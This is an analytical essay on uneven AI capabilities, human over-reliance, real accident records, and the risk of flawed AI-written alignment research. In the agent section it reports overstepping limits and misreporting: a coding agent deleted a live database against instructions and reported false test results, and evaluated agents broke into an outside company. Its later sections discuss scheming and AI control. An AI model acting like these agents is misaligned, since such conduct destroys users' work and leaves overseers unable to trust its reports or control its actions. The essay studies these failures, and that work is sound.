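Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are weaker. The spans represent the gaps between points the AI knows. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot is 6.8 metres on average. If spans over 6 metres are unsafe, an engineer who relies on the 5-metre average will approve the bridge even though most of the walk is on unsafe spans. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around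 a typical task is exactly twice the average gap, so a benchmark that tests every gap once will understate the expected error by half.

A user who can't see the gaps has to use the AI for everything or not at all, and using it is worthwhile only if q is at least 1/(3λ). Improving the AI by doubling the number of known points halves the expected error but doesn't remove the unevenness. With twice as many supports, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

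If users could see the expected error for each task, they could rely on the AI only where it is strong. Suppose the AI is just good enough for a user without this information to break even. Gans's formulas imply that a user with the information would rely on the AI for about 62% of tasks and gain about a third as much as they would from perfect answers to every task. The information helps most when the AI is weak or its mistakes do more harm, and helps less as the AI improves.

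Developers could also fill the worst gaps. Adding a known point in the middle of an 8-metre gap reduces users' average error 16 times as much as adding one in the middle of a 2-metre gap. Both additions raise the score equally on a benchmark that tests each gap once, so developers who aim for a higher score have no reason to start with the worst gap.

The model is not based on data. Gans assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is. In practice, many people ask about common subjects, which training data also tends to cover well, so they may meet fewer gaps than he predicts. He also assumes that users care about their average gain, so many good answers can make up for a bad one. This makes the problem look milder than it is, because good answers can't make up for an error that nobody can undo.

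### Doctors and pilots

People in medicine and aviation often supervise machines, so researchers also want to know whether these supervisors can still notice the machines' mistakes. Margondai and colleagues review a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After AI assistance became routine, experienced doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before.

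If the doctors had lost skill, they would be less able to catch the AI's errors. But the study included only 19 doctors and compared two periods in which the patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. Two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial by Ladabaum and colleagues found that the same class of AI did not improve detection.

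The evidence from aviation is better established. Margondai and colleagues cite work by Casner and colleagues (2014) showing that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, which they need to do when the automation fails.

Office workers may also check an AI's work less when they trust it more. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 office workers about 936 uses of generative AI, and those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This doesn't show that trust reduced critical thinking, because people may also trust the AI more on easy tasks, which need little thought.

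Margondai and colleagues conclude from past experiments that people working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The largest synthesis, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), pooled 106 experiments, most of which predate today's language models and used simple classifiers. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

### Attempts to correct people's trust

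Training may make over-reliance worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants a short course on using GPT-4 effectively, which improved their work on the shoe tasks. On the brand task, consultants who took the course were right 60% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who had GPT-4 without the course. A difference that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the course had no effect, so the evidence of harm is modest. But there is no sign that learning to use the model effectively helped consultants recognize when to ignore it.

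*AI and jobs* reports that two ways of working actively with the model helped consultants handle the limits of its abilities better than passive use did. But the consultants chose how to work, so the more careful or able ones may have chosen the better methods.

Explaining how a system reached its answer is another possible remedy, though Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite research by DeStefano and colleagues (2022) suggesting that algorithms people can interpret may lead them to worse decisions. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance. These features make people stop and think, for example by asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

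Displaying a system's confidence would give users something like the information that is so valuable in Gans's model, but only if the confidence is lower when the system is wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that language models mostly claimed 80% to 100% confidence regardless of accuracy. Someone who needs 95% accuracy can't use such a display to separate good answers from bad ones. The newer agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were better calibrated. Displaying their confidence could therefore correct a user's overall level of trust, but it might still not show which answers to check.

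### Trusting too little

People can also overcorrect their trust in a model after seeing it fail. In the predictions Vafa and colleagues collected, people changed their estimates 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. If a model failed a basic question about colour, people were likely to change their view of whether it could answer a hard chemistry question. That would be sensible with a human student, but a model with uneven abilities might fail the colour question and answer the chemistry question perfectly. Warning people by showing them a model's silly mistakes could therefore put them off using it for tasks it does well.

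Gans adds that people who have learned to avoid a system's weak areas may not notice when it improves there. In his model, when tasks vary in many ways, people are slow to find out where a system works.

The consultant experiment could show little about people who avoid AI, because the firm strongly encouraged its use and 97.6% of consultants who had GPT-4 used it at least once. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that where use is voluntary, early adopters are disproportionately men and people who are confident with technology. Too little trust rarely causes an honest AI failure, but it can do harm, for example when a doctor ignores a correct warning from an AI.

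### Individuals and institutions

Random assignment shows that access to GPT-4 caused the fall in correct recommendations, whereas a before-and-after comparison like the colonoscopy study can't establish cause. But the brand task took less than 40 minutes on average, and the consultants, who were early in their careers, did it only once, so they could not learn from their mistakes. They did have a reason to do well, because the firm withheld a bonus-related credit from the bottom 5% of performers. Vafa and colleagues' participants received $2.50 for a survey that took about 12 minutes, and their pay did not depend on being right. Both designs, like benchmarks, are poorly suited to studying very rare errors.

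Consultants and doctors also normally work in organisations that review their work. A reviewer who goes back to the interviews would catch the error in the brand task, although one who judges only the argument might make matters worse. Good checking is expensive, and whether it seems worthwhile depends on how accurate people think the system is. Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses 19, and a check that catches every error costs 0.3. If the system is 93% accurate, checking every answer turns an average loss of 0.4 into an average gain of 0.63. Above about 98.4% accuracy, checking costs more than it saves, and an organisation that goes by averages will stop doing it. If the organisation has overestimated the accuracy, or if a rare error costs far more than 19, checking may still have been worthwhile.

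## Accident investigations and records of deployed systems

Experiments on trust last under an hour and put nobody in danger, whereas accident records cover systems in daily use that could hurt people and that organisations were supposed to be checking. But investigators have to work backwards from a single outcome and infer the conditions that a laboratory researcher would have controlled.

To decide whether a real failure was honest, investigators need to know what the operators set the system to do, what it did, and which assumption proved false. The failure was honest if the system was still working on its assigned task, rather than towards something else, and the false assumption was about the world. Failures of hand-written rules are nearly always honest, because a rule has no purpose except the one its engineers gave it. Investigators need more evidence to judge learned systems. It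 also matters whether a person stopped the error, since harm that people catch early is usually reversible.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published two investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

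Exponent blamed the first impact on the Nissan. The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her, and the taxi could have avoided her only by commanding its brakes the moment she landed. It started braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Human drivers typically need more than a second to react, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

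An error by the car's own software caused the dragging. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, explains that the software chose its response to a crash according to the type of crash. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. This time the software mistook the collision for a side impact and ordered the car to pull over.

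Even that order should not have moved the car, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software didn't treat the spot as a place to stop. The car drove on at up to 7.7 mph. Its left-hand camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, and the software detected them briefly but never tracked them. Her body held back one of the rear wheels until its rotation no longer matched the others. The software diagnosed this as a fault in the car and brought it to a stop 8.8 seconds after it hit her.

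The car was carrying out a manoeuvre that Cruise had programmed to reduce danger after a crash, but it relied on wrong assumptions about where on the car the impact had occurred and where the lane ended. This was an honest failure, and no one stopped it. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote employee had seen and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car "already pulling over to the side".

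Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have looked before driving on, so would not have dragged the pedestrian. The taxi probably did no worse than a human at the hard task of avoiding someone who falls into the road, but it did much worse at the basic task of stopping to check afterwards, which any learner driver would have done.

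All 950 units of Cruise's driverless software had the same flaw. The company spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find when the error could recur, and it attributed the delay partly to how rare the circumstances were. It then wrote an update that would have kept the car still.

### Cars waiting for an answer

A fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights there. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed the replies.

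Backlogs of this kind appear suddenly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, cars wait a few moments. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour it holds 600 cars and the last one will wait half an hour. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car, but they fit the pattern in its testimony to city supervisors. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars managed the early stages of the blackout without much trouble, but the requests overloaded the system as it continued into the evening.

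Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo data cited by officials at the hearing include nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, instead says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The count of stoppages is more plausible, since one car can stall several times and Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts Waymo's whole fleet at a little over 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas.

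The stalled cars hindered the emergency response. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. It also reports that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

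Waymo had set its cars to be cautious at junctions where the traffic lights were out, so they asked for confirmation and waited for it before crossing. The rule assumed that someone would answer soon. That assumption failed when one event made hundreds of cars ask at once. Waymo says the rule dates from its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, emphasized a failure of operational management (Fortune, 2025). The two accounts are compatible, because the rule worked only if there were enough staff to answer the cars. The theorems on asking for help also assume that the mentor replies before the program has to act.

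People ended this failure, though slowly. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine, according to messages that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit (2026) republished. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

Waymo responded by giving its fleet information about regional outages, so that cars at dark junctions no longer need to request a human check. This removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a safeguard, and a mistaken instruction would now reach every car in the area. The change did not address crowds. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, after which Lurie asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

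### A repair that did not hold

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove onto closed freeway ramps and into closed lanes, and in June the company recalled 3,871 cars. According to the company's explanation, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software had either failed to recognise a construction zone or had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Both are honest failures. Software that steers a car into a closed lane to avoid another hazard is still aimed at driving safely, but it has ranked the two dangers wrongly.

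Waymo paused freeway rides in May, made changes and resumed later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that Waymo had already made corrections for similar incidents in May.

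Waymo told the Associated Press that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It hasn't published their cause, so the fault may differ from the one it repaired in June. If the fault is the same, the case resembles KataGo's, where training on known examples of the ring attack left the program vulnerable to slightly different versions.

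### The 737 MAX

The deadliest case in this section involved no machine learning. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, engineers wrote a rule called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

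On 29 October 2018 an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. The flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain corrected it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

Boeing had designed MCAS to keep the nose from rising too far, and the system followed its rule using the reading it had. Boeing's first mistaken assumption was that the one sensor would be right. It had also assumed that pilots would recognise a misfire and respond within about four seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS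 out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew didn't know it existed.

The same error had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, the day before the first crash. With help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, the crew stopped it by cutting power to the tail's trim motor, then flew on to Jakarta. Indonesia's investigators found that the crew's written report left out important details, including that step, and the next crew took off in the faulty aircraft the following morning.

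MCAS is evidence against the argument that an incompetent system limits its own damage. It was a very simple rule with a simple flaw, but it could still cause crashes that killed 346 people because Boeing had connected it to the tail and installed it in every 737 MAX.

### Missile warnings and air defence

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Its satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle to detect hot exhaust against the dark background of space. That night, sunlight reflected off high clouds into their sensors, producing the kind of signal that the engineers had assumed meant a missile.

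Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that the ground radars showed nothing, but he admitted he had been far from certain. The story rests largely on his own account, which became public only in the 1990s. Other people would also have had to act on the warning before the Soviet Union launched anything, so it is uncertain how close the error came to causing a war. The incident remains the clearest case of a simple sensing error that could have led to global catastrophe.

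Twenty years later, during the invasion of Iraq, nobody caught two similar errors in time. The US Army's Patriot system detects incoming missiles and aircraft and, depending on its settings, either advises its crew to fire or fires by itself. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence, and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, that the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and that the crew's training had taught them to trust the system. On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy fighter that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

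The operators in Kuwait were there to prevent this kind of error, but the system gave them a confident label, very little time and no other information to check it against. Petrov had a few more minutes and two reasons for doubt that didn't depend on the satellites.

| Case | Time in which a person could act | Information that did not come from the system | Did a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
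| Cruise taxi | About 9 seconds | None in time | No |
| Waymo blackout | Hours | Anyone on the street could see the cars | Yes, slowly |
| 737 MAX | Minutes, with the fault recurring | The crew could feel the nose drop, but had not heard of MCAS | Once, the day before the first crash |
| Soviet alarm | Minutes | Ground radar, and knowledge of what an attack would look like | Yes |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | Almost none | No |

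Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and people wrote about each one because it was striking. But the cases are consistent with the experiments on trust, in which people tended to follow the AI when they had no sign that it was wrong.

### Agents that delete data

The most common serious accidents with AI software agents involve data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told it to change nothing without permission, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he was able to restore it.

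Lemkin had set the agent to build and maintain his application. It ran a command that deleted data, apparently while trying to fix what looked like an empty database. The agent may have been wrong about the state of the data, which would make the deletion an honest mistake. But the only evidence of its reason is the explanation it produced afterwards, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened. Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented data and reported false test results, and the false reports are harder to excuse as mistakes. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects customers whatever the agent's reason was.

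Another accident that month has a clearer cause. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that types commands into a computer, to move some files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead, so each file overwrote the last one. The whole loss came from one early assumption that the agent didn't check. Bengio and colleagues list recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the tasks that look simple but are still difficult for leading systems.

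Developers have begun to test for this. While training one coding model, OpenAI noticed that the model was more likely to destroy data when it found changes a user had made while it was working. The company trained later models alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the models for leaving those edits alone. It also built a test of whether a model preserves the user's work and avoids destructive commands. GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, scored 0.66 on it, and GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, scored 0.88.

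That is quick progress on a known fault, and OpenAI has released more capable models since. The score doesn't measure the chance of losing data in ordinary work, because the test is full of situations likely to lead a model to delete something. The harm from a deletion also depends on backups, which the test can't measure. A model that scores 0.88 is safe enough for a project only if the project is backed up hourly.

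Two incidents from 2026 are harder to classify as honest failures. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had entered the systems of real organisations during security tests that people had misconfigured. If the models believed those systems were part of the exercise, they were doing their assigned task and the failure would be honest. Deciding this would take evidence of how they responded to signs that the systems were real, because a model that noticed such signs and continued would be a different case.

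In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked an outside company. METR investigated and judged that the agents were driven mainly by interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody had asked them to break into another company to find out. They were capable and persistent, but they were pursuing something other than their task, so this was not an honest failure, although the two incidents look alike from the victim's side.

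### What accident records leave out

Investigators can often establish in great detail how a failure happened. Exponent, for example, could time events in the Cruise crash to a hundredth of a second. Such detail is enough to prove that a type of failure occurs outside the laboratory, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens.

No known failure of an AI system has caused a global catastrophe. This is evidence against a high risk from the systems used so far, but it doesn't rule out a lower one. If the risk were one in 50 each year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be about 82%. Organisations have also only recently begun to give AI agents control over important systems, so past years are a weaker guide to future ones.

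Near misses are a substitute, since there are more of them, but people often don't report them. Commercial aviation has long tried to encourage reporting, and since 1976 pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. Even so, the report from the flight before the Lion Air crash was incomplete and left out the most useful warning available.

Companies also control much of the evidence. By the morning after the accident, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff who met regulators that day relied on a video to show this and did not mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The DMV complained that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people,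 but no regulators. It found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Smith (2024) points out that the firm represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors'.

In a statement of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for more transparency and reporting. They write that incidents of malfunction and misuse are growing, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent ones. Use of AI has also grown enormously, so more incidents doesn't necessarily mean that each use has become more dangerous.

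*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while the newspaper's analysis of federal data shows that crashes per million miles fell. No similar rate can be calculated from reports of deletions by coding agents, because they don't include the total number of sessions. People post about losing a database but seldom about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

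Counting how often a system is used can also make its record look worse. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in a review of the Patriot's performance that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. That gave the system perhaps millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. An error rate that would look excellent in a test was enough to kill three allied airmen in less than two weeks.

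Estimates made in advance can be badly wrong too. After the first 737 MAX crash, analysts at the US aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal accidents over its roughly 45-year lifetime, or one every three years. The second crash came within five months, when Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of the planes.

### The comparison with human error

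People also make all these mistakes. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew, under great stress, reported that it was descending towards them. In 2017 a tired engineer at the software company GitLab, working late to fix a fault, deleted a live database because he was connected to the wrong server, and several of the company's backup methods did not work. The relevant comparison is between an AI system and whoever would otherwise do the job, and driving is the only field with anything close to good figures for that comparison.

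Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A year earlier it claimed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. These figures depend on the company's choice of human benchmark, and the comparison is less certain for minor crashes because human drivers fail to report many of them. But gaps this wide would remain even with a fairly large error in the benchmark, and federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation.

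The figures for deaths are much weaker. American drivers had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 28% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death, and would have to cover nearly 240 million to bring that chance down to 5%. Cruise had even less data. The woman its car dragged was the first pedestrian its cars had injured in over five million miles. One such injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000.

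An average per mile also hides changes in the kind of error. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation which found that robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving but add others, such as disrupting emergency crews. A count of crashes would not include the ambulance that waited 40 minutes in the blackout. Human drivers also struggled with the dark junctions, and Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the outage, but human drivers, unlike the robotaxis, don't all stop and wait for the same office to answer.

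The crash figures can therefore be right and still leave out the failures that matter most for catastrophe. In a hypothetical city, human drivers injure 1,000 people a year, and an automated fleet that replaces them all injures 180 in a normal year. If the fleet also shares one flaw that would injure 10,000 people in a single day, and that flaw is triggered once a decade on average, it adds 1,000 injuries a year to the long-run average. The total would be 1,180 a year, so the city would be worse off with the fleet. It would also have about a 37% chance of going ten years without discovering the flaw.

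## A scenario: AI-written safety research that looks right and is wrong

None of the failures in the accident records came close to causing human extinction. Writers who describe how an honest mistake could do so usually imagine AI systems making errors in the research that is supposed to make stronger AI systems safe. Christiano and Rohin Shah both acknowledged that a well-meaning system could build an unaligned successor.

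Alignment research tries to get AI systems to aim at what people intend. It has no accepted method for doing this with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, so many researchers hope that AI of roughly human ability will find one.

### From a plausible answer to a dangerous system

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that this plan typically ends in disaster through "slop", work that looks fine at first glance and isn't. His argument has four steps:

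1. A company builds an AI that can greatly speed up research, and its safety team asks the AI how to make superintelligence safe.
2. The AI gives a plausible answer with a flaw in it.
3. Nobody spots the flaw. The only real test would be to build a superintelligence, which could kill everyone, and the team's experience comes from much weaker systems.
4. The company builds the stronger system using the flawed answer and lets it improve itself. By the time anyone notices the mistake, it is too late.

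The superintelligence in step 4 pursues a wrong goal, so the catastrophe itself is a malign failure. Only the bad advice in step 2 could be an honest failure. It meets all four conditions for an honest catastrophe: the problem is new, the flaw isn't apparent from the answer, people act on the advice, and they get no second attempt.

Wentworth expects the obvious checks to fail as well. The team might ask the AI to attack its own proposal, but it is much easier to find arguments that satisfy a particular group of researchers than to find a real solution. Someone might examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers), but its answer could still be wrong.

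*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out a more formal version of this scenario. It distinguishes undetected errors from sabotage by the AI and from research that simply fails. If the research simply failed, everyone would know that the problem remained unsolved, but with undetected errors people wrongly believe they have solved it. In the paper's scenario, each generation of AI helps to estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, so an error at any stage can undermine the later estimates. If each estimate independently had a 95% chance of being sound, all the estimates in a chain of ten would be sound only about 60% of the time.

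### Why the errors would be persuasive

The argument works only if there is reason to expect errors that people miss. Wentworth gave one in the discussion that followed his post. Developers train an AI by rewarding outputs that evaluators approve. When evaluators can't check the work properly, they make predictable mistakes, and an output that benefits from those mistakes can get more reward than a correct one. He therefore expects the same AI to produce real breakthroughs in fields where people can verify the results, but slop in alignment. Toner's explanation of why AI skills stay uneven also depends on whether people can check the work.

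Suppose that 1% of an AI's draft answers are right, 5% are wrong in ways a reviewer misses, and the reviewer rejects the rest. If the AI is rewarded for each answer the reviewer accepts, five out of six rewarded answers are wrong. In a field where an automatic test catches 99% of the errors the reviewer misses, about 95% of the rewarded answers are right. Even if the AI starts out equally good in both fields, training pushes it towards the truth in the field with the test and towards persuasive errors in the one without.

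People can judge some tasks reliably even without an automatic test. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, which people do well even though they would struggle to write down the rule. The problem arises on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. An AI may also make strange mistakes on these tasks that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, a research agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

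Good individual studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. Suppose a scheming AI has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests, a safe AI always passes, and researchers initially consider the two equally likely. If the tests are independent and the AI passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming AI pass every one, the chance that it is scheming falls only to about 9%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share more hidden assumptions than human research does, because copies of one model would write much of it.

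Scientists often recover from shared errors because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Their mistake was not dangerous, and better experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 eventually corrected it. A company that was wrong about the safety of a superintelligence might not discover its mistake in time to prevent a catastrophe.

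### Demski's cliff

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, developed the idea soon after Wentworth's post. When he asked language models for something new in his own mathematical work, they often gave him a plausible-looking proof that assumed its conclusion in one of the steps. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1, which he tested next. He concluded that models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming correct.

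Those models are now old, and much stronger ones solve research-level mathematics. But this is poor evidence against his worry. Programs can check many mathematical answers, so we should expect models to improve quickly at mathematics if he is right.

Demski describes the danger as a cliff. An AI performs extremely well on everything people can easily test, but its skill drops sharply just beyond that. People assume it will be equally good there, and the AI may assume so too if it can't detect its own weaknesses.

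One critic replied that slop is just what a weak AI produces. If the AI's safety ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for improving itself should fail in the same way, and no superintelligence would result. Demski answered that a company can quickly test whether an improvement works now and discard it if it doesn't, but must wait much longer to see its long-term effects. An AI could therefore be good enough to help build its successor without being good enough to make that successor safe.

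The critic also thought it made little difference whether the AI gave a false answer or admitted that it didn't know, because people would build superintelligence anyway. Demski considered an honest "I don't know" much better than convincing slop. He wanted researchers to work on AI that recognizes the limits of its knowledge, even if this sped up AI progress in general. But he accepted that sharing such advances would be a bad idea if the leading companies didn't care whether their own AI judged it safe to proceed.

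### Safety research that a computer can score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how well AI agents do research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. Two of the ten are close to honest failure: making claims that a source doesn't support, and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

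For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and proposed another. The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

Here b is the untrained model's result on a test and s is the trained model's. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests, which is the nth root of the product of n values. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test, 60% on another and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest test. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

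For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. The agents reduced the faults but did not remove them. In two comparisons on flattery, for example, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method also outscored the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

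The study is good evidence that AI can do useful safety research when people have already worked out how to measure the fault. The choice of measurements mattered, and when the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues say their approach could fail on unknown or rare faults, because agents would have no score to improve. The scenario depends on faults that may appear only in systems more capable than today's.

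They also tested something closer to the scenario by using one model to align a slightly stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The two models were close in general capability (156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index), and the alignment scores came from an automated audit. The result therefore supports handing over alignment work in small steps, provided the audit still measures the right things at each step.

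### Research that only an expert can judge

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no automatic score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

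The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. Humans helped only with practical matters, such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One of the questions, about honest failure, asked for a detector that would flag when the data reaching a certain type of prediction model no longer matched the model's assumptions. The agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small experiments. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although it had about 110 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Anyone who believed the paper might have given up on a useful safety tool.

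Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents abandoned attractive claims when their experiments failed to support them, and the main agent caught the error all five times an assistant agent misreported a result. The systems worked hard on the assigned question and judged it badly, which is nearly the plainest kind of honest failure.

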